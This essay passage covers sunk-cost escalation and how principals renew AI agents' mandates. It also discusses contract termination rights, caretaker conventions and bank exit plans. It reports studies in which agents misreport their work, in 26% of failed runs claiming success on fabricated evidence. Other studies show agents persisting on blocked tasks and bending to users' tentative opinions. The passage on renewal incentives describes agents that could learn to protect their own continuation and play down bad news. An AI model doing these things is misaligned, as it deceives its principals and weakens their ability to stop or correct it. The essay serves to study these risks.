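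Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, offers another explanation. People tend to measure gains and losses from a starting point, and each further dollar they lose hurts less than the one before. Suppose a company has lost $100,000 on a project and could spend another $44,000 for a chance of getting all $144,000 back. On average, this bet makes money only if the chance of success is above 31%. Now suppose that the pain of a loss grows with its square root. In thousands of dollars, stopping hurts by √100, or 10, and failing after another attempt hurts by √144, or 12. If p is the chance of success, the company will continue when

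12(1 − p) < 10

which means when p exceeds 17%. Between 17% and 31%, the company makes a bad bet because of what it has already lost. A new manager who regarded the $100,000 as gone and counted from today would turn the same bet down.

People who have already invested may also be more optimistic. When Arkes and Blumer asked about the radar plane's chance of financial success, students whose company had nearly finished it estimated 41% on average, and those whose company hadn't started estimated 34%. Arkes and Blumer couldn't tell whether the students continued because they were optimistic or became optimistic to justify continuing.

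The desire to save face depends on an audience. In a 1979 experiment, Frederick Fox and Staw asked people to play administrators, and those told that their jobs were insecure and their policy was unpopular committed more to a failing course. Politicians sometimes argue in public that stopping a project would waste the money already spent on it. In 1981, when Congress was reviewing the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, a canal project, Senator Jeremiah Denton said that ending it after spending $1.1 billion would be "an unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars". As Arkes and Blumer acknowledge, Denton may have had other reasons to support the canal, but he evidently expected this argument to persuade people.

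Organizations also have reasons for continuing that an individual acting alone would not. A department may owe its budget to the project, a supplier may depend on its orders, and a manager may have promised results to a board.

In *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (2012), Sleesman, Conlon, McNamara and Miles pooled about 35 years of research on the causes of escalation. They grouped the causes into the project's prospects, the decision-maker's psychology, social pressure and the organization's structure. Sunk costs, personal responsibility and closeness to completion were generally associated with greater persistence, but no single bias explained all of it. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, an essay by Gwern, notes that the causes in this meta-analysis range from protecting one's image and conflicts between principals and their agents to a lack of information or alternatives. Some of these causes are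 mistakes, while others are reasonable responses to the situation.

The pooled results can't settle how strong the effect of responsibility is, because they combine experiments in which people often had no way to identify the right decision, and because some of the failed replications came later. *Putting Escalation of Commitment in Context*, a 2018 review by Sleesman, Lennard, McNamara and Conlon, covers research on individuals, groups and organizations and calls for more attention to the setting in which people decide. Rice's doctoral thesis, *Escalation of commitment behaviour*, traces the history of the field and finds serious problems in it, including that researchers use several names for the phenomenon.

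### A world's fair and a nuclear plant

Jerry Ross and Staw looked for escalation in real organizations. Their *Expo 86: An Escalation Prototype* (1986) follows the government of British Columbia as it prepared a world's fair in Vancouver. In 1978 the planners had in mind a modest transport exhibition that would cost about 80 million Canadian dollars. By 1985 the budget had grown to about $1.5 billion, and the province expected to lose more than $300 million.

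The fair's chairman, Jim Pattison, recommended cancelling it in 1984, when a labor dispute was threatening construction. Premier Bill Bennett decided to go ahead. By then contractors were building the site and other countries were preparing to take part, so cancelling would have lost the province money and goodwill. Bennett had also staked his government's reputation on the fair.

Ross and Staw argue that the reasons for continuing changed. At first the province expected economic benefits. Later its leaders needed to justify themselves and save face, and by the end many businesses, agencies and politicians had come to depend on the fair. Their account makes bias plausible, but the budget figures can't confirm it. The figures combine money already spent with money still to be spent, so they don't show whether cancelling in 1984 would have been cheaper than continuing. The fair also drew about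 22 million visits, and its deficit doesn't count what visitors spent elsewhere in the province.

Ross and Staw's *Organizational Escalation and Exit* (1993) is about the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island, New York. *Vicarious entrapment*, a study of how people honor other people's sunk costs, opens with the same plant. In 1965 the Long Island Lighting Company planned to have it running by 1973 for $70 million. The cost was approaching $2 billion by the late 1970s, and the company eventually spent over $6 billion. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, federal regulators required better plans for evacuating people near nuclear plants. Suffolk County concluded in 1983 that safe evacuation was impossible and refused to take part in a plan. The company still finished the plant in 1984 and later tested it at low power. In 1989 it agreed never to run Shoreham commercially and to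 hand it over to the state for $1.

The company had a strong financial reason to continue, though this may look like an extreme case of throwing good money after bad. A regulated utility recovers the cost of a power plant through its customers' bills. If the company had abandoned Shoreham on its own, regulators might have made shareholders bear the loss, which could have bankrupted the company. The money was already spent, but the chance of recovering it from customers still depended on what the company did next, so losing that chance was part of the exit cost.

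Under the 1989 settlement, the state let the company raise its rates and recover most of its investment without running the plant. The company then gave up the plant. This suggests that fear of ruin had mattered more than pride, at least in the 1980s. That fear explains less about the 1970s, when the company had spent much less and would have lost much less by abandoning the plant.

Some people in the nuclear industry understood how construction could limit later choices. Arkes and Blumer quote an executive who wanted to start building plants before opponents noticed. By the time they objected, the executive said, "we'll have a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground". This tactic, which Arkes and Blumer present as a way of exploiting a bias, would also work on an unbiased regulator, because a nearly finished plant needs little more money.

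### When persisting makes sense

In *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, Gwern doubts that the sunk-cost fallacy does individuals much harm. In real projects, past spending often carries information about the future, while the textbook version of the fallacy assumes it carries none.

Suppose a document worth $100 is certainly in one of ten boxes, and each box costs $20 to search. On average, the search will take 5.5 boxes and cost $110, so it isn't worth starting. But if someone starts anyway and finds nothing in the first five boxes, the rest of the search will take three boxes on average and cost $60, so it is worth continuing. An observer would see someone spend $100 without result and then spend more, but the decision to continue is right. It would be wrong if five empty boxes were a sign that somebody had thrown the document away.

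Preston McAfee, Hugo Mialon and Sue Mialon develop this argument in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (2010). They ask how likely the next dollar is to complete a project, given how much has already been spent. If that chance rises with spending, as in the search through the boxes, past spending is a reason to continue. If it falls, as it did for the agent that kept asking for another $30,000 to finish a database, past spending is a reason to stop. Past spending is irrelevant only if the chance stays constant.

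They also point out that a manager's time is limited. Someone with a year left before retirement may sensibly finish a mediocre project, because a better one wouldn't produce results in time. An agent with two months left on its mandate is in the same position, although its principal may not be. A reputation for finishing projects can also be valuable, since suppliers and employees are more willing to commit to a company that rarely abandons them.

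Gwern finds convincing examples of wasteful persistence mostly in organizations and suspects that competition and politics cause them. The British government privately regarded Concorde, the supersonic airliner it built with France, as a commercial disaster, but political and legal obstacles, including a treaty with no exit clause, kept both governments from withdrawing. A politician who would lose office by cancelling such a project benefits from continuing it at taxpayers' expense. Since this explanation doesn't require anyone to be confused about sunk costs, teaching politicians to ignore the past wouldn't help. The remedy would be to change the treaty or the politicians' incentives.

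These explanations hardly apply to some experiments. In Ronayne and colleagues' experiment, people learned nothing by keeping the worse lottery, came no closer to finishing anything, and would have broken no promise by giving it up. Bias is therefore a much better explanation for the 23% than for Shoreham. But few renewals involve such a clear choice between a better and a worse option, so the figure is weak evidence of how often principals renew by mistake.

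Professional basketball provides evidence from real decisions with large sums at stake. Staw and Ha Hoang found in 1995 that teams gave more playing time to players they had picked early in the annual draft, even after accounting for how well they played. Teams might have had good reasons, such as believing that early picks had more potential. Colin Camerer and Roberto Weber tested several such explanations in 1999 and found that the effect shrank but didn't disappear. Organizations therefore probably escalate out of bias, but less than the 1995 result suggests.

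### Whose decision was it?

The principal of an AI agent falls between Staw's two groups. It chose the agent and set the goal, but the agent chose the lease, the mechanics and the software. If Staw was right about responsibility, the principal should find it easier to give up the agent's commitments than its own. It can also save face by truthfully saying that the agent made the mistake.

People can feel bound by someone else's spending. Arkes and Blumer rewrote their radar plane story to be about an airline company instead of "you", its president. The share of students who would finish the plane fell from 85% to 64%, still far above the 5% who would start one. Some of the gap between 64% and 5% may again come from how close the plane was to completion. Białek and colleagues describe research by Christopher Olivola in which people were more willing to keep eating a bland cake because somebody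 else had put time, effort and money into baking it.

In the experiments in *Vicarious entrapment*, people who took the perspective of an earlier decision-maker, or felt some connection to them, invested more in that person's failing choice. A manager who has exchanged messages with an AI agent every day for six months might feel a similar connection to it, though whether people do is an open question.

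Choosing the agent is the decision for which a principal is most clearly responsible. In a 1982 experiment by Max Bazerman, Rafik Beekun and David Schoorman, people who had promoted an employee later judged that employee's poor results more favorably than people who had not made the promotion. In 1988, Schoorman found the same pattern in a real organization, where supervisors gave higher ratings to employees whose hiring they had supported and lower ratings to those whose hiring they had opposed.

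The manager who argued for using an AI agent may therefore judge it too generously when its mandate comes up for renewal. Suppose the repair shop is losing money and could close cheaply. Closing it might suggest that the agent had failed, so a manager who wants to defend the agent may argue for keeping the shop open. It would help to ask separately whether the company would open this shop today and whether it would choose this agent today, since the agent may have run a hopeless shop very well.

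Check-ins may also shift responsibility back to the principal. If an agent signs a lease on its own, the principal can later regard the lease as the agent's mistake, but a principal that approved it at a check-in has to admit its own mistake. Requiring approval can stop some bad commitments, but it may make the remaining ones harder to abandon.

### Remedies

Ross and Staw advised organizations to have someone other than the person who started a project decide whether to continue it. Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput found some support for this in a 1997 study of 132 California banks over nine years. When senior managers left, banks tended to set aside more money for bad loans and write more of them off. New managers presumably found it easier to admit that their predecessors had lent badly. They also had a selfish reason, since writing off old loans early makes their own later results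 look better.

Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested this advice in a working organization in 1989 and found that separating the two decisions helped only under certain conditions. In a 2022 replication, Thomas Schultze and Stefan Schulz-Hardt tested whether a change of responsibility reduces escalation. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists the result as mixed in its entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy*. The person who takes over also needs some distance from the original manager. *Vicarious entrapment* suggests that a close colleague or loyal successor might continue the project for that manager's sake.

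People can also evade such a policy. Gwern cites a 2002 study by Gerry McNamara, Henry Moon and Philip Bromiley of a bank that tried to reduce escalation among its loan officers by monitoring a loan more closely, or giving it to someone else, if the borrower's risk rating worsened. In response, officers became slower to lower the ratings. Gwern judges that the policy still did more good than harm. An organization that sends every troubled mandate to a second manager could expect the first manager to report less trouble.

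A stopping rule that the principal sets in advance avoids some of this escalation, because the principal decides what counts as failure before anyone has a failure to defend. *Deescalation Strategies* (1992), by Itamar Simonson and Staw, compared several remedies in a laboratory and found that setting a minimum target beforehand was among those that reduced commitment to a losing product. William Boulding, Ruskin Morgan and Richard Staelin reported in 1997 that managers were more willing to stop a failing product launch if they had committed to a decision rule in advance or had taken over the decision from another manager.

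A badly written rule can end good projects. Chip Heath found in 1995 that people who set a budget often stopped when it ran out, even if a little more money would have brought a larger return. A limit of $80,000 on the repair shop's database would have stopped the project when another $30,000 was still worth spending. A better rule would apply the renewal inequality and specify in advance what evidence would change its figures, such as an estimate of remaining work that doesn't fall as money is spent.

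Simonson and Staw also found that people committed less to a losing product when a bad result was less threatening to them, and when they expected to be judged on how they made the decision rather than its outcome. The support for both remedies has since weakened. Barton and colleagues found that reducing the risk attached to a project's failure had no benefit in their organization. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues repeated the accountability experiment in 2021 with materials as close to the original as possible but could not reproduce its effects, according to FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*. Lower penalties for admitting failure may still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as getting bad news sooner.

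Explaining sunk costs to managers is probably the least promising remedy. An economics professor gave Arkes and Blumer's ski trip question in class to 61 students who had studied sunk costs that semester. A third of them chose the more expensive trip, about the same share as psychology students who had never taken economics.

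## Whether AI agents escalate commitment themselves

An agent may lead its principal to keep paying for a failing project, even if the principal has no attachment to it. Between check-ins, the agent decides whether to spend more on an approach that isn't working. At renewal, the principal may also ask the agent whether the work should continue. An agent that shared the human tendency to persist with failing projects could therefore waste money during its mandate and then recommend renewing it. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they might have acquired this tendency.

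### One model in four roles

Barkett and colleagues looked for escalation of commitment in 6,500 trials on o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025. In 2,000 of them, the model faced Barry Staw's choice between two company divisions and had $20 million to split between them in the second round. To create a sense of responsibility for the first choice, the prompt warned the model that its continued employment depended on sound judgment.

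| Average amount given to the division chosen first | It had done badly | It had done well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model had chosen it | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor had chosen it | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

The students in Staw's experiment gave $13.0 million to a failing division they had chosen themselves. The model gave about a third as much, and it gave slightly less when it had chosen the division itself than when it had not. Barkett and colleagues call this rational divestment. But either choice is defensible in Staw's scenario, and the model may favor whatever has done well recently, in which case an agent like it could abandon a good project after one bad quarter.

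In another 2,000 trials, the model advised a vice-president who had made the first choice and now wanted either to put more money into the same division or to switch. This is the closest of the four studies to a renewal, but its results are hard to interpret. The model "supported" staying with a recovering division 5.6% of the time and leaving it 85.8% of the time. For a failing division, the figures were 0% and 12.6%. Barkett and colleagues describe support both as agreeing with the vice-president and as favoring more money for the original division. On the first reading, the model rarely agreed with either choice for a failing division. On the second, it favored a recovering division mainly when the vice-president wanted to leave it. Neither reading fits how the model behaved when deciding alone, when it gave recovering divisions about 70% of the money.

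The most alarming result comes from 500 trials in which two copies of the model exchanged three rounds of messages about a failing division. They escalated 46.2% of the time when one copy decided and the other advised, and 99.2% of the time when they decided as equals, a gap too large to be due to chance. The trials with a single model measured dollars rather than how often it escalated, so comparing them with these trials can't show how much the discussion itself contributed. The results table also mistakenly repeats the escalation rates as the consumer division's average share of the money, giving 0.462 for one group and 0.992 for the other. Those figures can't produce the overall average of 0.487 in the same table. Teams of agents now do a lot of long-running work, so someone should repeat this experiment on current models.

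In the last 2,000 trials, the model played a vice-president of finance who had championed a failing division for more than twenty years. The character's job was at risk and their stock options depended on the division. They were also getting divorced and had a child's college tuition to pay. On average, the model gave the division 68.95% of a $50 million budget.

There was no control group. Barkett and colleagues compared the average with an even split, but the stock options might have led the same character to favor the division even without any past investment in it. The prompt also told the model to weigh sunk costs, reputation and legacy, so the model may just have been playing its assigned role. The 2,000 runs are less informative than they sound, because the reported quartiles imply that at least about half of them gave either 64.61% or 83.60%. Still, the result is a reason not to write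 an agent's instructions as the story of a founder who has staked everything on the shop.

### Disguising the experiment

A model may recognize Staw's experiment from its training data and give the answer it has learned is sensible. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested for this with gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. Some prompts named the psychological effect under study, while others presented the task as routine work. Some used a textbook story and others an invented one. In every version, mentioning past spending changed the share of decisions to continue by less than two percentage points, compared with about 35 points in people.

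When the prompt named Solomon Asch's study of conformity, the same model agreed with a group's obviously wrong answer 83% of the time. It never did so when the name was omitted. Recognizing a famous experiment can therefore change this model's behavior, but it didn't produce a sunk-cost effect. However, the sunk-cost prompts stated that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective, and principals rarely get such clear information at a renewal.

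Other questionnaires have given mixed results. Bose cites a 2026 study by Pagliaro that found weak or negligible sunk-cost effects in eight models. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Malberg and colleagues in which models recommended continuing failing projects when the prompt mentioned sunk costs. *CogBias* treats this as a risk for AI-assisted project management. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) includes a test of how long people and models stick with goals they would do better to abandon. Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro persisted about as much as people, while other models ranged from very low to very high persistence. A principal that changes its agent's model may therefore change how readily the agent gives up.

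### Dead ends

An agent on a long mandate makes each decision with a record of its earlier work in view. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested how such a record affects nine models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The models searched small collections of invented documents to answer questions such as which organization the curator of a fictional event had founded. Xiao and Yu first gave the models a fabricated record of ten searches. In one version the searches followed a lead that didn't produce an answer, and in the other they turned up irrelevant documents.

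Eight of the nine models were less likely to switch to the productive trail after the dead-end record than after the irrelevant searches. For seven of them, the difference was between 3.6 and 17.4 percentage points. Opus 5 switched 15 points less often, but still did so in about 85% of runs. Qwen3-Next's rate fell much further, from 87% to 23.5%.

Describing the searches in the record as a previous assistant's rather than the model's own made no detectable difference. This counts against self-justification, Staw's explanation for human escalation. The model may instead have taken its next searches from the names and leads in the record. Some persistence may also have been sensible, as in the search through ten boxes. If the record itself steers the agent, a new agent that reads its predecessor's full log could continue in the same wrong direction.

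### Blocked tasks and long runs

Coding agents often keep working after they have good evidence that they can't finish. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models software repairs that they could normally attempt, then broke the working environment, for example by making the files read-only. In the cases that only outside help could fix, the agents saw enough evidence to know this in 98.6% of runs, after seven or eight steps on average. They then made about 39 more tool calls, and 34% of the runs reached the 80-step limit. The two GPT-5.6 models never reached it, but they still made 10 or 11 more calls on average.

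Chen and colleagues also gave the agents a tool for handing the task to a human, with instructions on when to use it. The share of runs that exhausted the budget fell to 6.7%. The agents could already end a task and report that their work was unverified, so the change may have worked by making it clear that handing over was acceptable. It also led agents to give up too early in ten runs, where they handed over a problem that would have cleared up after two failed calls.

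Chen and colleagues blame training that rewards agents for completing tasks. An agent trained this way might persist even if it had spent nothing so far, so this may not be escalation of commitment in the strict sense. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because it didn't vary how much the agent had already spent. The principal pays for the extra calls either way.

*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) provides some evidence for the training explanation. Models trained on longer runs recovered better from setbacks, but did worse on some tasks that models trained on shorter runs could solve. The models trained on longer runs would write a working script, notice a minor formatting problem and break the script while trying to fix it. On one task, a model trained on longer runs succeeded in three of eight attempts and took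 23 rounds on average, compared with five of eight attempts and 13 rounds for a model trained on shorter runs.

A long run isn't in itself a sign of failure. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that failed runs were 14% to 112% longer than successful ones, depending on the coding agent. But hard tasks take longer whether or not the agent succeeds. When different agents attempted the same task, those that succeeded took more steps than those that failed.

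Agents may also continue because they haven't detected their failure. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by seven models, most of them from 2025, and marked the point after which each run never recovered. In 82% of the runs, the agent carried on well past that point. In 24% it mainly tried to repair the wrong problem, and in 15% it mainly repeated the same approach. However, the first visible sign of trouble typically came around step 16, after the point of no return around step 12. One agent failed to enter the right folder, got no error message and built a whole website in the wrong place.

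For a principal deciding whether to renew a mandate, the agents' reports are more worrying than their persistence. In 26% of the failed runs, the agent claimed success on fabricated evidence, usually starting at or after the point of no return. A principal that relies on such an agent's account could be told that a project is going well when it can no longer be saved.

### The agent as adviser

AI advice might also help principals overcome their own sunk-cost bias. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a research company that began as a British government unit, tested this in August 2025 with 3,793 adults in the UK and the US (*How does LLM use affect decision-making?*, 2025). Participants imagined that they had booked a hotel room for a club meeting and that a library then offered a better room for free. Some were told they had paid the full $300, which they couldn't get back, and others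 only a $30 deposit.

Without AI, people who had paid in full were 29 percentage points more likely to keep the hotel room. The gap was 16 points among people who had to message an AI assistant before answering. The assistant, built on Google's Gemini Flash 2.5, advised them to choose the library whatever they had already spent. Results did not improve significantly when using the assistant was optional, or when it asked questions instead of giving advice. People who had used it did no better on a later question about a cinema ticket, which everyone answered without AI.

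The trial may overstate both the bias and the benefit. People who had paid only the deposit still owed $270 for the hotel, so some of the 29 points may reflect the remaining cost rather than the sunk cost. 94% of the people without AI finished the survey, compared with 70% of those who had to use it. BIT acknowledges that under worst-case assumptions about the people who dropped out, the benefit could shrink substantially or reverse.

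The assistant also reduced people's tendency to judge a decision by its outcome, which matters at a renewal because a good agent can be unlucky. One unlucky trip made people without AI 32 percentage points more likely to switch to a taxi route that was worse on average, but made those who had to use the assistant only 10 points more likely to switch. However, the assistant made people more susceptible to a decoy, an inferior offer that makes another one look better. In both the hotel and taxi questions, the assistant was judging a decision it had played no part in, unlike an agent that advises on its own mandate.

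The wording of a question can also influence an AI adviser. *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, 2026) reports that leading models respond far more strongly than people to defaults, suggestions and highlighted information. These nudges led models to both better and worse choices. Some newer reasoning models were closer to humans in sensitivity, but only in certain configurations and with a lot of computation. An earlier version, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025), describes nudges that can be as simple as labeling one option the default.

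Renewal questions often contain the same nudges as the experiment, though it wasn't about renewals. A form may list "extend for six months" as the default, or a manager may write, "We're inclined to continue. Do you agree?" The agent's recommendation may then reflect the question more than the project. To check, a principal could ask two separate copies of the agent, with stopping as the default for one and continuing for the other. If their answers differ, the principal shouldn't give either much weight.

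Xiao and Yu found that some models are also swayed by a user's tentative opinion. In some trials, the user suggested a wrong answer, admitted to being unsure and asked the model to check. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell by 42 percentage points, largely because its searches turned up less of the evidence against the user's suggestion. Opus 5 showed no detectable effect. The order of the search results also mattered, but had little effect on most models when they received all the evidence in full. A principal would therefore do well to give its adviser the full evidence and keep its own opinion out of the question.

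### Agents rewarded with renewal

The agents in these experiments had no clear stake in being renewed. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) proposes giving agents such a stake. An agent that performs well would earn more authority and a larger computing budget, and would receive part of its reward only if it stayed for a minimum number of reviews. The design is meant to get careful work from agents that the principal can't fully monitor. Su claims only that software can make agents act as if their future mattered, not that they have feelings about it.

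A simplified version of Su's model shows how this works. Suppose careful work earns the agent 8 points a month after the cost of effort, and careless work earns 10 but gets the agent dismissed. Let d be the weight the agent gives to each month relative to the one before. Careful work is the better choice when

8/(1 − d) ≥ 10

which means when d is at least 0.2. An agent that ignores the future will be careless. If d is 0.9, careful work is worth 80 points in total, and 72 of them come after the current month.

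But the agent would lose those 72 points if its mandate ended, so a contract that raised its chance of renewal from 60% to 100% would be worth about 29 points to it, more than three months of careful work. Such an agent can be expected to prefer the long lease to the rolling one even when the rolling lease would be better for the company. It can also be expected to start new projects shortly before a renewal and play down bad news, much like Shleifer and Vishny's self-interested manager. Su notes that a sufficiently capable agent can learn to protect its own continuation. The proposed safeguards include checking results independently and letting the principal reset the agent easily, though a reset wouldn't release the company from a lease.

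There is very little evidence on whether real agents would behave this way. In Su's simulation, removing the rewards for staying changed the return on computing costs by only 0.1%, apparently because the other incentives were already strong enough. Su also ran 240 trials with real models. In half of them, the models were told that "your bonus and continued employment depend on demonstrating success", which had no detectable effect on how often they succeeded. But a sentence in a prompt is much weaker than a reward that shapes an agent's training, and the tasks were short exercises, such as scheduling a meeting, that gave the agent no chance to make itself harder to dismiss.

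A developer could create the same incentive by accident, even if its rules forbade self-preservation, by training agents on how often customers renew them.

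## Limits and exit terms a principal can set

A principal can limit in advance the commitments its agent may make on its behalf. A similar problem arises at every election, because a government that may lose can still sign contracts, appoint officials and borrow money, and its successor has to deal with the results.

### Debt that binds a successor

*Why a Stubborn Conservative would Run a Deficit* (Persson and Svensson, 1989) models a conservative government that knows a more free-spending one will replace it. The conservatives can't tell their successor how much to spend, but they can keep taxes low, borrow to cover the shortfall and leave the successor to repay the debt.

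A simplified version with invented numbers shows why this works. Suppose the successor would ideally spend $100 billion, but taxes harm the economy, and the harm grows with the square of the amount raised. If the successor spends g and inherits a debt of b, both in billions, it must raise g + b in taxes. It therefore picks the g that minimizes

(100 − g)² + (g + b)²

The successor spends g = 50 − b/2, where b is the debt, both in billions of dollars. Without any debt, it spends $50 billion. A debt of $20 billion cuts its spending to $40 billion and raises taxes from $50 billion to $60 billion.

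This also hurts the conservatives, because taxes are too low before the election and too high afterward, which does more harm than steady taxes would. They borrow heavily only if they care more about the level of spending than about this harm, which is what "stubborn" means in the paper's title. Spending ends up between the levels the two governments would choose if each held power throughout. A free-spending government that expects a conservative successor pays off debt instead, so that its successor will be tempted to spend more.

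In a rival model by Alesina and Tabellini, governments disagree about what to spend money on. A government that wants weapons and expects a successor that prefers welfare will borrow to buy weapons now, because the repayments will come mostly out of the successor's welfare spending. Both kinds of government therefore borrow more when they expect to lose power.

*An Empirical Investigation of the Strategic Use of Debt* (Pettersson Lidbom, 2000) tested the two models on 277 Swedish municipalities over seven elections. Right-wing local governments that were certain to lose took on 15% more debt than those certain to stay, while left-wing ones cut theirs by 11%, as Persson and Svensson's model predicts. A government's own expectation of losing can't be observed, so Pettersson Lidbom estimated it from how often power had changed hands in each municipality. This method works only if places with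 frequent changes of power don't differ from safe ones in other ways that affect debt. Pettersson Lidbom adjusted for population, income and inherited debt, among other things, and a statistical test found no sign of remaining differences. Still, four earlier studies had found no systematic evidence of strategic borrowing.

In both models, a government does more to bind its successor when defeat is more likely. An agent that cares about finishing its project might likewise sign longer contracts if it expects its principal to stop the work.

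### The last weeks before an election

Australia uses caretaker conventions, which are customs rather than laws, to limit how far a departing government can commit the next one. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Guidance on Caretaker Conventions*, they apply from the moment the governor-general dissolves the House of Representatives until the election result is clear or a new government takes office. During this period, the government continues routine administration but avoids major policy decisions, significant appointments and major contracts.

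Officials decide whether a contract is major by considering its value, whether it is routine, whether it needs a minister's approval and whether it entrenches a politically contentious program, so a cheap contract can count as major. If a major contract can't wait, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet suggests consulting the opposition, or warning the contractor about the election and adding a clause that lets the next government cancel. If an important post can't stay empty, the minister can appoint someone either in an acting role or for a term ending shortly after the caretaker period.

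New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet ranks such fallbacks. Ministers should first try to defer a decision. If they can't, they should find a temporary arrangement, such as extending a board member's term or rolling over a contract for a short period. They should make a lasting decision only if neither is possible, and only after consulting other parties to find out whether most of parliament supports it. They can usually carry out earlier decisions, but may need to consult if the step would be hard to reverse. Once it is clear who will form the next government, the outgoing ministers start no new policies. On important matters that can't wait, they follow the incoming government's advice even if they disagree.

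Australia's caretaker conventions take effect only when parliament dissolves, so a government can still sign a contract shortly before. In September 2014, about five weeks before the caretaker period began, Victoria's government signed a contract for the East West Link, a Melbourne toll road that the opposition had said it would not build. The opposition won the election and cancelled the road. Victoria's auditor-general put the total cost to the state at more than 1.1 billion Australian dollars, including money spent before the election.

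### The right to end a contract

A contract binds a customer much less if the customer can leave at any time for a modest price. US federal agencies include this right, called termination for convenience, in most of their purchasing contracts. Manuel, Lunder and Liu (2015), in *Terminating Contracts for the Government's Convenience*, trace it to a Supreme Court case about naval equipment that the government no longer needed after the Civil War. The agency doesn't have to show that the contractor did anything wrong. It pays for the work done so far, the costs of preparing for the rest, a profit on those costs and the expense of winding up. It does not pay the profit the contractor would have earned on the cancelled work.

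Suppose a contractor agrees to do a $1 million job that will cost it $900,000, and the agency cancels after the contractor has spent $200,000. Under ordinary contract law, the contractor could claim up to $300,000, which is its $200,000 in costs plus the whole $100,000 profit it expected. Under the termination clause, it receives about $222,000 plus the expense of winding up. If it rented a workshop for the job, it can also claim the remaining rent, provided it has made all reasonable efforts to get out of the lease.

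The agency has to pay something to cancel, because a promise that one side can drop for free generally isn't a binding contract. Manuel and colleagues add that suppliers would otherwise be less willing to deal with the government, which could then pay more for worse work. Courts also limit the right to cancel. An agency is in breach if it signs a contract already intending to cancel it, as one agency did when it extended a contract only until it could hire someone else. A private company might run into similar trouble if its agent promised a supplier two years of business while planning to leave at the six-month renewal.

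The value of a right to end a contract early depends on what the customer must pay to use it. HM Treasury's *Early Termination of Contracts* (2014), a letter to senior British officials, followed complaints in parliament about clauses that guaranteed suppliers their projected profits to the end of the contract. A government with such a clause can leave whenever it likes but saves little by doing so. The Treasury told officials to consider whether suppliers would bid without the clause, whether they could claim compensation anyway, and whether the payment is capped and depends on when the contract ends. It also warned that signing at certain times can raise the price, because the government will appear to have no choice. An agent that hurries to sign before its renewal date can face a higher price for the same reason. Whether a good clause is worth paying extra for depends on how likely the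 principal is to need it.

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, examined eight weapons contracts in *Defense Acquisitions* (2008). Each was worth more than $100 million, and the Defense Department had ended all of them since 1995. None had cost more to end than to complete. The contract for the Crusader, a 60-ton howitzer, had a price of $1.87 billion and a final settlement of $1.66 billion, most of it for work already done. Ending the contract saved about $210 million, and the Army reused more than $150 million worth of Crusader parts in a new cannon.

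GAO concluded that the cost of ending contracts is generally not a compelling reason to continue them. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because GAO's sample was eight contracts that the Defense Department had already decided it could afford to end. Any contracts that were too expensive to end would have been left out. GAO did find one case in which cost led the department to keep a contract. The Air Force planned to end its contract for the C-130J cargo plane, but kept it after estimating that ending it would cost between $450 million and $1.7 billion. The department's inspector general reported that the estimate might have been too high. In a later report, GAO noted that some uncertainties about the cost of ending a program remain until the program ends.

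### Money set aside for stopping

The US Anti-Deficiency Act generally bars federal officials from committing more money than Congress has granted. Manuel and colleagues explain that an agency must therefore have enough money for any termination charge before it signs a contract. An ordinary one-year contract needs no extra reserve, because the termination settlement generally can't exceed the contract price. For a contract of up to five years, a civilian agency must set aside either the whole price or the first year's price plus the estimated cost of termination. If a five-year contract costs $1 million a year and termination would cost $600,000, the agency needs either $5 million or $1.6 million when it signs. Such contracts also cap what the contractor can receive for cancellation between years, and the cap falls every year.

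Agencies rarely need the reserve. NASA terminated only 28 of 16,343 contracts and orders in fiscal 2010, according to GAO's *NASA Needs to Better Assess Contract Termination Liability Risks* (2011), cited by Manuel and colleagues. Congress has sometimes exempted a program from holding the reserve, which lets the agency buy more with the same money. In other cases, it has capped the termination charge an agency may agree to. One law set the cap at $842,047 for certain services at a Coast Guard base in Alaska.

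### Plans for leaving

After the financial crisis of 2008, regulators began requiring large banks to write resolution plans, which explain how a bank could fail without taking the financial system down with it. In 2016, American regulators judged that the plans of five of the eight largest domestic banks they reviewed were not credible. When Credit Suisse was close to collapse in March 2023, the Swiss authorities had a resolution plan for it, but they had to decide over a weekend and did not trust the plan enough to use it. They arranged a takeover by its rival UBS instead. The finance minister said that using the plan would probably have set off an international financial crisis. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, later concluded that the plan could have worked, but nobody can be sure who was right.

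Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has also required financial firms to prepare for leaving their technology suppliers. Before signing a contract, a firm must consider whether it could easily replace the supplier. It must keep a register of all its contracts for technology services and be able to terminate them in certain circumstances, such as a serious breach. For services that support critical functions, it also needs a documented and tested exit plan that identifies alternatives. The contract must provide for a transition period in which the old supplier keeps working.

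Most banks still find it hard to leave a supplier. The European Central Bank (ECB) collects data on the outsourcing contracts of the large banks it supervises. Its *Outsourcing register* (2024) covers 109 banks at the end of 2022. About 20% of their contracts with outside companies for critical functions were for work the bank could not take back, and 5% were with suppliers it could not replace. The ECB's *Outsourcing trends in the banking sector* (2025) reports that, a year later, 82% of the critical functions banks had outsourced to outside companies were difficult or impossible to move to another supplier, up from 80%. For 95% of those, taking the work back was also difficult or impossible.

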